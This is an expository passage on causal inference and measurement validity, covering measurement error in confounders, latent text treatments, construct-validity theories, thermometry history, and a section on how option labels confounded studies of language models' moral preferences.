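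Random error in a continuous treatment also biases the estimate, although the same error in a continuous outcome would not. Suppose each extra weekly hour of lessons adds 2 points to reading scores, but only 70 per cent of the variance in recorded hours reflects real differences. The estimated gain per hour will be about 1.4 points, because the errors make recorded hours vary more than actual hours without changing the scores.

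A different difficulty arises when researchers can't manipulate the treatment by itself. Political scientists often want to know the effect of a feature of a text, such as whether a campaign advertisement attacks an opponent. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), call such a feature a latent treatment, because researchers can change it only by changing the text, which may also change something else. They show that randomly assigning texts to readers is not enough to identify the feature's effect, that is, to derive it from the data and stated assumptions.

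Suppose researchers send voters real advertisements at random. Eighty per cent of the attack advertisements also say where to vote, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Telling people where to vote raises turnout by 5 percentage points, while attacks have no effect. Turnout will then be 3 points higher among people who receive attack advertisements (5 × (0.8 − 0.2)), and the researchers may attribute the difference to the attacks.

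They could make this mistake even if they had correctly classified every advertisement as an attack or not. Fong and Grimmer want to estimate the effect of the feature of interest when everything else in the text that affects readers is held fixed, averaged over the distribution of those other features. In this example, that effect is zero. A simple comparison of means recovers it if the unmeasured features have no effect on turnout, or if they are unrelated to whether the advertisement is an attack. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) imposes a similar requirement when researchers reduce each text to several features at once. Observational research relies on the same assumptions about omitted variables, and they are needed here despite the randomisation.

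The problem seems to be common. Fong and Grimmer examined 51 articles with text-based treatments, published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019, and all but one were about a latent treatment. Of the 29 survey experiments among them, 66 per cent had designs in which some other feature of the text might explain the result. Ninety-seven per cent used a single text for each condition, so researchers also can't tell whether the effect depends on the rest of the wording.

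As a remedy, Fong and Grimmer propose writing many versions of the text, then measuring and adjusting for other features. They did this in an experiment on whether information about earlier American legal commitments increases support for protesters in Hong Kong, and found a substantial effect in both runs. This method lets researchers take apart the bundles that Esterling and colleagues describe, but only to the extent that researchers can think of the relevant features and measure them.

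### Errors in the confounders

When researchers can't randomise, they usually measure the ways in which the groups differ and adjust for them. If they measure a confounder with random error, the adjustment removes only part of the bias. In a linear model with one confounder, and with the same variances of true values and errors in both groups, the part left over is

remaining bias = β × δ × (1 − reliability)

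where β is the effect of one unit of the confounder on the outcome, and δ is the difference between the groups' true averages on the confounder. Reliability is the share of the variance in the measured confounder, within each group, that reflects real differences.

Suppose the programme adds 2 points to reading scores, but the pupils who took it were already 5 points better at reading when it began (δ = 5). Each point of initial ability adds 0.8 points to the final score (β = 0.8). A raw comparison gives a difference of 6 points, 4 of which come from the head start. The researchers adjust for a reading test taken before the programme, which has a reliability of 0.7. The remaining bias is 0.8 × 5 × 0.3 = 1.2 points, so they report an effect of 3.2 points instead of 2.

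For example, among pupils who scored 50 on the first test, those in the stronger group are more likely to be able readers who scored below their usual level, while those in the weaker group are more likely to have been lucky. So even when scores are equal, the pupils in the programme are better readers on average. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, points out that this bias remains however large the sample.

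Measurement first has its best case here. With test tricks, the claim about scores was true and only the claim about reading failed. With a badly measured confounder, the claim about scores fails too, since the programme raised them by 2 points and not by 3.2. In an observational study that relies on adjustment, internal validity therefore depends on measuring the confounders well, or at least on knowing how badly one has measured them. A randomised trial escapes this, because δ is zero apart from chance. (Errors in effect modifiers, the characteristics on which the size of an effect depends, matter mainly when someone carries the effect to a new setting.)

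### Causal claims that survive poor measurement

Errors in measuring an outcome don't invalidate a claim about the measured outcome itself. *Measurement bias* concludes that unless researchers correct for error, they can be sure at most of an estimate for the measured version of a variable. That estimate may be all someone needs. For example, if the government pays districts according to pass rates, district A has earned its money with the 6 points, regardless of how much its pupils learned.

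Researchers interested in reading itself, rather than test scores, face a harder problem. Causal inference is often described as a missing-data problem, because each pupil has one outcome with the programme and another without it, and nobody can observe both. Edwards, Cole and Westreich (2015), in *All Your Data Are Always Missing*, extend this description to measurement error, which adds to the missing information. If the test is fallible, researchers have not observed even the outcome that occurred.

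Researchers can also sometimes test whether there is any effect despite measurement error. When a yes-or-no test makes the same errors in both groups and has a factor above zero, the pass rates differ if and only if the true rates do. An unreliable test can then show that a programme had some effect, although it understates the effect's size and researchers need more pupils to detect it. This may not hold when the programme changes the errors. In the table's last row, a programme cut the share of adequate readers from 40 to 30 per cent but left the pass rate unchanged.

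A noisy confounder spoils the usual test of no effect, because a programme that does nothing would still appear to add 1.2 points after adjustment. Pearl derives a replacement for linear models. Let *X* be the treatment, *Y* the outcome and *W* the noisy measure of the confounder. If *X* and *Y* are related only through the confounder, then

cov(*X*, *Y*) = cov(*X*, *W*) × cov(*W*, *Y*) / (var(*W*) − var(error))

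where "cov" is the covariance, a measure of how far two variables move together, and "var" is the variance. Suppose the two covariances on the right are 0.6 and 0.5, the variance of *W* is 1.5, and 0.5 of that is error. If there is no effect, the covariance between treatment and outcome should be 0.3. A researcher who ignored the error would expect 0.2 and might mistake the other 0.1 for an effect.

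Researchers can sometimes also recover the size of the effect. In the simplest case, the yes-or-no outcome, they divide the observed 2.8 points by 0.7 and get back to 4. Pearl shows how to make a similar correction, which he calls effect restoration, for a misclassified confounder.

Suppose a useless programme runs in schools with 1,000 pupils, of whom 800 have a keen head teacher. In the comparison schools, only 200 of 1,000 pupils have one. Under keen heads 60 per cent of pupils read adequately, and under other heads 40 per cent. The programme schools have 56 per cent adequate readers and the comparison schools 44 per cent, a gap of 12 points that is entirely due to the heads. The district keeps records of which heads are keen, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The gap between programme and comparison schools is 6 points among pupils whose heads are recorded as keen and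 8 points among the rest, so adjusting for the records leaves more than half of the false effect in place.

In any group of *N* pupils, however, the number whose heads are recorded as keen should be 0.8 times the true number plus 0.1 times the remainder. Solving for the true number gives

true number = (recorded number − 0.1 × *N*) / 0.7

| Group | Pupils | Keen head according to the records | Keen head after correction |
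|---|---|---|---|
| Programme schools, adequate readers | 560 | 392 | 480 |
| Programme schools, all pupils | 1,000 | 660 | 800 |
| Comparison schools, adequate readers | 440 | 128 | 120 |
| Comparison schools, all pupils | 1,000 | 240 | 200 |

The corrected figures give 480 adequate readers out of 800 under keen heads in the programme schools and 120 out of 200 in the comparison schools, which is 60 per cent in both. The same subtraction gives 40 per cent under the other heads in both sets of schools, so the false effect has gone. Researchers can make this correction without finding out which heads the district misrecorded. Pearl's general method makes the same correction for confounders with any number of categories by inverting the matrix of error rates. It can also handle error rates that differ between groups, if researchers know the rates for each group.

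Pearl gives two reasons why accurate measurement still matters when researchers can correct for error. First, correction makes estimates more variable. Dividing by 0.7, for example, increases the margin of error by 43 per cent. Second, if the assumed error rates are wrong, so is the corrected estimate. In the case of the test tricks, researchers who believed that specificity was still 0.9 in both groups would divide the false gain of 6 points by 0.7 and report a gain of 8.6. Researchers can sometimes detect very wrong error rates because they imply a negative number of pupils, but the rates in this example wouldn't.

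Researchers can estimate the error rates by remeasuring a subsample more carefully, or assume a range of plausible rates and report the range of effects that follows. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derive conditions under which proxies for an unmeasured confounder are enough to recover the causal effect, in some cases without any outside study. None of these methods requires an accurate measure in the main study, but all of them require knowledge, or at least defensible assumptions, about the errors in the measure.

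### Moral preferences that depended on the labels

Measurement error and confounding can also occur together, as they did in the research on language models' moral preferences that Lin discusses. In an earlier study, Takemoto asked models to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", which differed in who would die when a self-driving car's brakes failed. From their choices he calculated how much they favoured, for example, the young over the old or larger groups over smaller ones. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the study with LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small open model, on 50,000 scenarios and got virtually the same results as Takemoto had for that model. The almost complete reversal that Lin reports came from this model.

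With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. This habit could look like a moral preference because Takemoto's procedure had distributed the characters unevenly between the options. In scenarios about numbers, the first option spared the larger group about 75 per cent of the time, so a model that always chose the second would seem to prefer saving fewer lives. The choices were a poor measure of moral preference, and the position of the options was confounded with their content.

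Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios, which removes the confounding, and found that some models chose more or less at random on several dimensions. But balancing doesn't make the answers consistent. LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct, the largest model in their rewording tests, gave the same answer under all 16 versions of the prompt in only about 13 per cent of scenarios. It was most consistent about saving more lives and about saving humans over pets. These tests used open models, so the reversal is not evidence about the GPT models in Takemoto's study.

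They conclude that the models are not capable of moral reasoning in dilemmas. This is a stronger claim than the finding that the earlier method doesn't measure stable preferences, since a bad instrument may miss something that is there. They did check one alternative explanation, that the models couldn't follow the instructions, by adding scenarios in which one option killed people and the other spared everyone. The models chose accurately in these easy cases even when the prompt changed.

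It isn't always obvious which changes to a prompt shouldn't affect the answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) tested models on 2,939 interpersonal dilemmas from a Reddit forum. In about 38 per cent of them, verdicts stayed the same after superficial edits but flipped when the story was told from another point of view. Changing "Case 1" to "(A)" can't matter morally, but people may reasonably judge a quarrel differently depending on who describes it, so some of these flips may be sensible responses to a different story rather than measurement errors.

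## Can a measure be validated without causal knowledge?

In the reading trial, errors in a measure undermined causal claims. Validating a measure may also require causal knowledge. On one influential account, "this test measures reading ability" is itself a claim about causes. If so, nobody can settle what a score means before asking causal questions, which is the order some psychometricians prefer.

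### Validity as a causal relation

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test scores. An attribute here is much the same as a construct, except that it has to be real.

On this account, a test doesn't measure an attribute just because the two are correlated. In a primary school, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. But shoe size doesn't measure reading ability, since learning to read doesn't make a child's feet grow. Borsboom argued in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, that if measuring were only a matter of correlation, everything would measure everything else to some extent, and every test would be valid.

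Researchers can easily overlook the requirement that the attribute exist. A language model may endorse the statement "I worry about the future", and its answers to an anxiety questionnaire may be highly consistent with one another. As Lin points out, this consistency doesn't show what the score refers to in the model, if anything. Human anxiety presupposes a persistent self and a body that can come to harm, and nobody has established either in current language models.

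If this account is right, researchers have to start thinking about causes before they finish measuring. But the causal claim behind a valid test is different from the one the study investigates. District A has to know that differences in reading ability produce differences in test scores, but it can know this without knowing whether the programme improves reading. A modest version of "measurement first" is therefore still possible, in which researchers establish the causal claim behind the test before they investigate the programme's effect.

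The definition is also less demanding than it looks. Borsboom accepts that it makes a test either valid or not, and that unreliability and biased questions don't directly affect validity. District A's test would stay valid even if the lessons drilled pupils in its question formats, because better readers would still score higher. Yet with that test, a useless programme appeared to add 6 points to the pass rate. The definition also makes a reading test a valid measure of tiredness if tired pupils do worse on it.

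Borsboom leaves the question of how well a test measures to the technical literature on psychometrics. This is consistent, but it means a test that is valid in his sense can't by itself support a causal claim about reading. Researchers also need to know that the programme doesn't affect scores except through reading ability, which is another causal claim.

### Networks of correlations

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a standard that sounds much less causal. In their view, scientists explain what something is by stating the laws in which it occurs. They called a set of interlocking laws a nomological network. The laws can be statistical, but some must involve things people can observe. To validate a test, researchers assume that it measures the construct, derive predictions from the network and check whether the predictions come true.

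Their example is an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how far painful electric shocks impair students' thinking. The test is almost unrelated to social class and vocational aims, which counts against ambition. If the current theory of anxiety can accommodate the correlations researchers found, and predicts none where they found none, they can be fairly confident that the test measures proneness to anxiety.

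The definition of a network doesn't mention causes, but the example relies on them, because experimenters deliver the bad news and the shocks. Cronbach and Meehl also say that retesting people after an experimental intervention is more powerful than retesting them after events the experimenter didn't control.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) write that "We do not first 'prove' the theory, and then validate the test", nor the reverse. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the design of the study. Researchers have to decide which to doubt based on how well other evidence supports each.

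A loose network makes this decision hard. One scale in a well-known personality inventory was originally built to pick out psychopathic patients, but hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors and high-school dropouts also scored high on it. Cronbach and Meehl say clinicians would have guessed all of these results, and they treat the hunters and the actors as support for the scale. A sceptic might ask which groups' high scores would have surprised the clinicians. Borsboom thinks most such networks in psychology are "nomological sketchwork". The more recent article *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argues for abandoning the networks and judging psychological theories by how well they explain.

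Even a precise set of correlations may not single out one construct. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, show this for measures that researchers derive from texts. Software turns each document into a list of numbers, and researchers treat the distance between two lists as a measure of, say, how novel a scientific paper is. Suppose the wording of papers depends on their novelty *c* and their topic *z*, which are independent and follow the same bell-shaped distribution. A model that learns only from the texts can't tell the pair *c* and *z* from the pair

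0.8*c* + 0.6*z* and 0.8*z* − 0.6*c*

because the mixtures are also independent, have the same distribution and account for the texts equally well. What a researcher calls novelty may thus be partly topic. To separate the two, Li and colleagues say, researchers need further assumptions or interventions. For example, they can rewrite a paper to remove its claims of novelty while keeping its topic, and see how much the score changes.

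Psychologists who validate a questionnaire usually know more than this model assumes, since they have theories about what should correlate with what. But many of those theories are causal. For example, they expect anxious people's palms to sweat because anxiety makes palms sweat.

### Arguments for an interpretation

Samuel Messick, like Kane, tied validity to the interpretation and use of scores. He saw it as an overall judgment based on many kinds of evidence, including the consequences of using a test. In the version of Kane's approach that Freiesleben and Zezulka describe, researchers state the intended inference, list the conditions it needs and gather evidence for and against each. If the evidence falls short, they narrow the inference and check again.

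How much causal knowledge validation requires depends on the inference drawn from the scores. Suppose district A uses its June scores to decide which pupils get extra help in September. It needs to know that pupils with low scores usually struggle the following year and that this pattern will continue, but not why. Even shoe size could serve this purpose if it predicted well enough. But if the district wants to say that a pupil got a low score *because* she reads poorly, its argument has to include the causal claim that Borsboom and his colleagues put into their definition of validity.

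Critics think this flexibility stretches the word too far. According to *Whose consensus is it anyway?*, "validity" can refer to a fact about a test, namely that it measures what it purports to measure, or to an evaluation of an interpretation, which need not involve measurement. Borsboom was puzzled that Messick applied the concept even to attributes that aren't real, because he couldn't see how a test could measure something that doesn't exist.

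The accounts conflict less than this suggests. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, connects both accounts to scientific realism, and Freiesleben and Zezulka follow him in treating them as complementary. Someone can validate a *use* of a score with very little causal knowledge, but it is hard to see how they could defend the claim that the score measures an attribute without any causal knowledge.

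### Measures built from their parts

The causal account assumes that the attribute produces the answers, which psychometricians call a reflective model. Other measures follow a formative model, in which the components make up the construct. For example, one index of social integration adds up points for attending religious services, taking part in community groups, having close friends and being married. Being married is part of social integration as this index defines it, rather than an effect of it.

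Such an index seems to be invalid on the causal account, which looks like an objection to the account. A defender could reply that the index summarises several things and doesn't measure a further one. Causal knowledge is still necessary to validate the items in the index, because the number of friends people report should depend on the number they have.

The harder problem arises when researchers treat the index as a cause. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, discusses an analysis of 76,362 participants in the Nurses' Health Study. After adjustment for factors such as age, education and diabetes, the most integrated quarter developed coronary heart disease at a rate 21 per cent lower than the least integrated quarter. When the researchers looked at the components separately, however, attending services more than once a week went with an 18 per cent lower rate,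 and the others showed no clear association. (Even the association with attendance may be due to confounding.)

Suppose attendance is the only component that matters, and each extra point for it prevents 5 cases per 1,000 people. If people with one more point on the whole index average 0.4 points more for attendance, an unconfounded regression will estimate that each index point prevents 2 cases per 1,000 (5 × 0.4). But a campaign that raised everyone's index by a point through new friendships would prevent none, and one that raised it through attendance would prevent 5, so no single number can describe the effect of social integration without specifying which component changes.

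VanderWeele still offers a causal interpretation of the 2. In a hypothetical trial, each person in one group receives a combination of components drawn at random from people who score 7, and each person in the other group receives a combination drawn from people who score 6. The regression estimates the difference in outcome between those groups. This gives the number a causal meaning, but it doesn't show which component to change. The index is less of a problem when used as an outcome, provided that its users value the components equally.

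Reflective measures can fail in the same way. Researchers often defend them with factor analysis, which tests whether a single unobserved variable could account for the correlations among the answers. VanderWeele objects that a good fit does not show whether that variable affects anything else, since any effects could come from the separate things the questions ask about. In one popular life-satisfaction scale, four of the five statements are associated with mortality, while "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" has effectively no association with it. If one underlying satisfaction both produced all five answers and affected survival, the fifth statement should show an association too.

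### Changing the attribute to test the measure

A direct way to find out whether scores respond to an attribute is to change the attribute. Borsboom says that full control over the attribute would be the strongest possible evidence of validity. A researcher with such control would know, for instance, how to shift Mr Brown's attitude to the United Nations just enough to raise his expected score on one question from 0.90 to 0.92.

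Real experiments are cruder. Suppose researchers want to validate an anxiety questionnaire. They tell half of their volunteers, chosen at random, that they will have to give a speech in ten minutes, and the average score in that group is 6 points higher. In a simple linear model,

change in score = change in attribute × effect of attribute on score + effect by other routes

Randomisation gives the experiment internal validity, so the announcement caused the 6 points. To conclude that the questionnaire responds to anxiety, the researchers must also assume that the announcement made people more anxious, and that the last term is too small to explain the result. If volunteers guessed what the experimenters hoped to find and adjusted their answers, that alone might account for all 6 points. So to validate the measure, the researchers need an internally valid experiment and must also name the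 cause correctly, which is the other kind of construct validity.

Researchers who test an anxiety questionnaire by having volunteers give a speech need evidence from outside the questionnaire that the speech raised anxiety. They can rely on sweating palms, or on the common knowledge that most people dread giving speeches. They can also change anxiety in another way, for example with a calming drug that volunteers can't tell from a placebo. If scores rise with the speech and fall with the drug, it is much less likely that volunteers were only guessing which answers the researchers expected, because they would have had to guess correctly in both experiments.

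VanderWeele describes a test that doesn't require knowing how much the attribute changed. If one variable produces all the answers, an intervention on it should change each answer in proportion to its loading, which is the strength of its link to that variable. Suppose three questions have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. An intervention that raises the variable by half a unit should raise the answers by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and an intervention of any other size should change them in the same ratio of 4 to 3 to 2. If the third answer doesn't change, either no single variable produces all the answers or the intervention affected some of them directly.

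Some attributes may be impossible to change, as general intelligence is on certain theories. Borsboom doesn't think this rules out measuring them, because his definition requires the attribute to cause the test scores but doesn't require researchers to be able to change it. He draws a comparison with length, which would exist even if nobody could lay rods end to end. On this view a test could measure intelligence, but researchers would have only observational evidence that it does.

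A test may also measure differences between people without tracking changes within a person. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden hold that models of differences between people can be causal without applying to any individual. Vocabulary might work like this. Cleverer people may know more words because they have picked up more over the years, but a pill that made someone cleverer wouldn't teach them new words the same day. An experiment that gave people the pill and tested their vocabulary that day would wrongly suggest that vocabulary has nothing to do with intelligence. Weinberger objects that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within people. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) disputes this. In the vocabulary example, Weinberger could say that intelligence does act within each person, but slowly.

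### Thermometers, and whether the circle is vicious

Researchers thus seem to need causal knowledge to validate the very measures they use to establish causes. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes the same problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To read temperature from the height of a mercury column, one has to know how the height depends on the temperature, but to find that out by experiment, one would already need to know the temperature. In Chang's account, people solved this problem in stages.

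The developers of thermometers started from touch, which is enough to distinguish a hot bucket from a cold one. Early instruments without a numerical scale mostly agreed with touch and were more consistent. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The instrument gives one reading, so it made sense to trust it over touch.

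People could use these instruments to establish rough laws, such as that water always boils at about the same temperature. Closer study showed that the boiling point varies with air pressure and other factors, so instrument makers specified the conditions more carefully. They could then mark the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer and divide the space between them evenly.

Thermometers filled with mercury and with alcohol agreed at the two temperatures used to mark their scales but disagreed in between. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to settle which was right by mixing equal amounts of water at those two temperatures, assuming that the mixture's temperature would be halfway between them. The mercury thermometer's reading was closest to the midpoint. But the assumption holds only if warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature,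 and nobody could check that without a thermometer they already trusted.

In the 1840s, Victor Regnault found a test that needed less theory. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air of different densities. This counted heavily against mercury as a standard, though it didn't prove that air thermometers were accurate. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule used ordinary thermometers to work out how far real gases depart from ideal behavior, and those results were then used to correct gas thermometers.

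No step required the measure it was meant to produce, so the circle isn't vicious. A rough measure was enough to find a rough law, and the law then exposed faults in the measure. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl told a shorter version of this story to argue that psychologists could improve their measures in the same way. The Binet scale, an early intelligence test, was first accepted because its scores agreed with teachers' judgments. But by 1955, they wrote, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would look for what had distorted the teachers' judgment or held back his schoolwork.

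A rough measure can help identify a better one only if its errors have little in common with the candidates' errors. Suppose teachers' impressions correlate 0.6 with pupils' true reading ability, test A correlates 0.9 with it and test B only 0.5. If all the errors are independent, the impressions will correlate 0.54 with A (0.6 × 0.9) and 0.30 with B. Choosing the test that correlates more strongly with the impressions then correctly selects A, even though the impressions are less accurate than A. But suppose neat handwriting impresses the teachers and also earns marks on test B, so that the errors in the impressions and in B correlate 0.5. The correlation between the impressions and B rises to about 0.65, and the same method selects the wrong test. Whether two measures' errors share a cause is a causal question, so even this method needs some causal knowledge at the start, though it can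 be rough and open to revision.

Thermometry had other advantages that psychology often lacks. Its laws held with little variation, so even small disagreements between instruments were informative. Samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading, while the highest correlation in Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety example is 0.68, which leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. People could also agree, by touch, on which of two buckets was hotter. By contrast, if one psychologist means only open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them that a test is valid will convince the other that it isn't. People, unlike water, also change their behaviour when they notice they are being measured.

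The obstacles are more serious for some constructs than for others. Teachers can change reading ability by teaching, and can hear whether a child is reading better, so district A has at least two rough checks that don't depend on its test. Researchers may have no intervention that reliably changes general intelligence. They may be refining a single scale for life satisfaction when life satisfaction isn't a single thing.

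## If a causal inference is unsound, is there anything to generalise?

Suppose district A's keen head teachers account for its whole gain in pass rates, and the reading programme did nothing there. Asking whether the programme's effect would also occur in B then seems pointless, because there is no effect. Persson and Wallin (2015), in *The (misconceived) distinction between internal and external validity*, describe this as a common argument for putting internal validity first, since without it there is "nothing to generalize". Jiménez-Buedo and Miller, who collected the statements by Hogarth, Guala and Thye, found much the same idea in the work of the sociologist Jeffrey Lucas.

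The argument works for some claims about B but not others. The claim "the effect that the programme had in A would also occur in B" is false if the programme had no effect in A. But the officials in B are deciding whether to buy the programme, so they need to know whether it would improve reading in B. It could do so even if it had no effect in A, for instance because B's teachers have more time to use the materials.

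Some definitions make the argument look stronger than it is. *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting* attributes one to Lesko and colleagues, in which external validity concerns whether "an internally valid effect" is an unbiased estimate of the effect in the target population, the people someone wants to apply the result to. Under this definition, an unsound study can't have external validity because the term doesn't apply to it. But the officials can't learn from the definition how far the study's estimate is from the effect they would get.

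### Do the two kinds of validity trade off?

Many methodologists also believe that researchers can gain internal validity only by accepting less external validity, and vice versa. Guala asserted this in 2005, two years after he put internal validity first. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has called the trade-off a "well-known methodological truism".

Jiménez-Buedo and Miller point out that the two beliefs are hard to reconcile. If there is a trade-off, researchers should be able to change an experiment so that it gains external validity and loses internal validity. But if external validity requires internal validity, they can't gain the first by giving up the second. It is also puzzling that an experiment could lose external validity by gaining internal validity, since strengthening a prerequisite should leave external validity unchanged or improve it.

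The puzzle is real if each kind of validity is all or nothing, but it mostly disappears if they come in degrees. Suppose A's researchers can choose between two designs. In the first, their own staff teach the lessons and supervise every session. The researchers would be 95 per cent sure that the programme caused any gain, but would see only a 50 per cent chance that a gain produced this way would also occur with B's ordinary teachers. In the second, ordinary teachers give the lessons with less supervision, and the figures are 80 and 75 per cent. The chance that the programme caused the gain *and* that the gain would occur in B is 47.5 per cent with the first design (0.95 × 0.5) and 60 per cent with the second (0.8 × 0.75). Internal validity is still necessary, since this combined chance cannot exceed 80 per cent in the second design, but giving up some of it can improve the chance of a finding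 that carries over.

Jiménez-Buedo and Miller also doubt that there is a general trade-off. The usual explanation for one is that experiments are artificial, but they argue that no meaning of "artificial" supports this explanation. If it means that people behave differently when they know a researcher is watching, this threatens internal validity as well. If it means that the task is a poor stand-in for what the researchers want to study, as when they treat putting tokens into a common pool as cooperation, that is a failure of construct validity and does not improve internal validity either. Critics also object to particular procedures, such as keeping the players in an economic game anonymous. The problem there is that the researchers have fixed a background condition at one level, and they would have the same problem if they studied only groups of friends, which nobody would call artificial.

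Field experiments are also not always less artificial than laboratory ones. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller imagine researchers who introduce money into a remote community that has never used it. This would surely be stranger for the people involved than doing sums for a reward in a laboratory.

Their main example is a field experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran for twenty weeks at ten day-care centres in Haifa. In the fifth week, six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children ten or more minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres rose, and it stayed up after the centres dropped the fine in week seventeen. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had been punctual partly because they didn't know what would happen if they were late, and that once the fine showed them what lateness would cost, some decided to pay.

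Gneezy and Rustichini warned that their result might depend on details such as the size of the fine, even though, on the standard view, a field experiment like theirs should be easy to generalise. A sceptic could also doubt their explanation of the result. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller observe that repeating the experiment in other countries and with other kinds of lateness would address both worries. They take this as evidence against a trade-off between internal and external validity, since a single change would improve both.

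It shows that researchers can sometimes improve both at once. But repeating an experiment costs money, so they may still have to choose when their budget is limited. Shadish and colleagues had described one such trade-off, in which organisations that let researchers assign treatments at random are probably less typical than those that only let them collect data. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller set this aside in a footnote as pragmatic "in the least thrilling sense of the term", but anyone who commissions a study has to deal with it. Their argument does refute the idea that controlling an experiment more tightly inherently makes the result less general.

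### Can internal validity depend on external validity?

Persson and Wallin think both beliefs are mistaken, because the two kinds of validity depend on each other too much for either to come first. They argue this most fully in an earlier paper, *Why internal validity is not prior to external validity* (Persson and Wallin, 2012).

One of their examples is research on overconfidence. Psychologists ask people which of two cities has more inhabitants, and how sure they are of the answer on a scale from 50 to 100 per cent. On average, people are surer than they should be. But some researchers found that the effect disappears if the questions are a random sample of those that people ordinarily face, rather than an unusually hard set. The scale may also contribute. Someone who is only guessing will be right half the time, but she can't report less than 50 per cent. If she reports 50 for half of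 the questions and 60 for the other half, her average is 55, and she appears overconfident by 5 points.

Psychologists therefore needed to know how hard ordinary questions are outside the laboratory to understand what they had found inside it. This isn't quite the claim in the paper's title, because overconfidence itself didn't need to occur outside the laboratory, and psychologists learned that it might not. These questions and this scale did produce too much confidence, but it was a mistake to describe that finding as a general fact about human judgment.

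Much depends on which sense "internal validity" has. In Campbell's modest sense, it means that something in the treatment made a difference. In Guala's sense, as Persson and Wallin explain, it means that the experimenter has properly understood the main causal factors and how they interact. Persson and Wallin's examples count against putting internal validity first only in Guala's sense, since it is hard to understand how a mind works in a laboratory without knowing what it is accustomed to. In another example, people's judgments of how far apart two stimuli are depend on the range of stimuli the experimenter presents. Persson and Wallin write that a misleading estimate obtained this way has perfect internal validity, and also that external validity is a requirement for internal validity in such cases. Both statements can be true only if the first uses Campbell's sense and the second uses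 Guala's.

They also argue from the meaning of "cause". On some traditional theories, one thing causes another only if the second always follows the first. A single failure elsewhere would then refute a causal claim about A, so nobody could establish a cause by studying one place. But these theories need to add "in the same circumstances", or almost nothing would count as a cause. The circumstances in A and B are different, so a failure in B would not refute the claim about A. If a causal effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, the effect can be 4 points in A and zero in some third district.

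Evidence from elsewhere can still *support* a local causal claim, a possibility Persson and Wallin raise in the 2015 paper. Suppose A's officials think there is an even chance that the programme explains the gain in their botched comparison. If well-run trials in ten similar districts all find that the programme works, they support a general claim that should make A's officials more confident about their own schools.

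### The error as a sum

The dispute becomes more tractable if one stops asking which kind of validity an estimate has, and asks how far the estimate is from the number that the officials in B want. Leaving chance aside,

estimate from A − effect in B = measurement error + confounding bias + difference between settings

The confounding bias is the estimate minus the programme's true effect on test results in A. The measurement error is the true effect on test results in A minus the effect on reading itself in A. The difference between settings is the effect on reading in A minus the effect on reading in B. The three add up to the estimate minus the effect on reading in B because the other terms cancel, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are.

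Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, derived a version of this with the signs reversed. They call the average effect in the population PATE, the average effect among the people in the study SATE, and the difference in average outcomes between the treated and untreated groups *D*:

PATE − *D* = (PATE − SATE) + (SATE − *D*)

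The first bracket is the error from studying some people and not others. The second is the error from comparing groups that were not alike. If the study covers *n* of the *N* people in the population, the first bracket equals

(*N* − *n*)/*N* × (average effect among the people not studied − SATE)

For example, if a trial covers 1,000 of 10,000 pupils and finds an effect of 4 points, but the effect among the other 9,000 would be 6 points, applying the trial's result to all 10,000 gives an error of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points. The error is zero if the trial includes every pupil, if the effect is the same in both groups, or if the researchers only want to know about the 1,000.

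Imai and colleagues explicitly leave out measurement error. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, include a term for the difference between the variables researchers measure and the ones they care about. They also split the error from comparing unlike groups into two parts, since treated people may have been different from the start or may respond differently to the treatment. They conclude that there is no reason to think any of these biases is worse than another before looking at a particular case.

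The errors in an estimate can be added in any order, but the size of each depends on which is worked out first. Suppose a proper trial in setting A uses a test that rewards drilled pupils. The programme adds 4 percentage points to the share who read adequately, but 6 to the pass rate. In setting B it would add 10 points to the share and 15 to the pass rate. If we correct for measurement first, the test overstates the effect in A by 2 points, and the effect on reading is 6 points smaller in A than in B. If we correct for setting first, the effect on pass rates is 9 points smaller in A than in B, and the test overstates the effect in B by 5 points. Either way, the trial's estimate of 6 is 4 points below the effect on reading in B.

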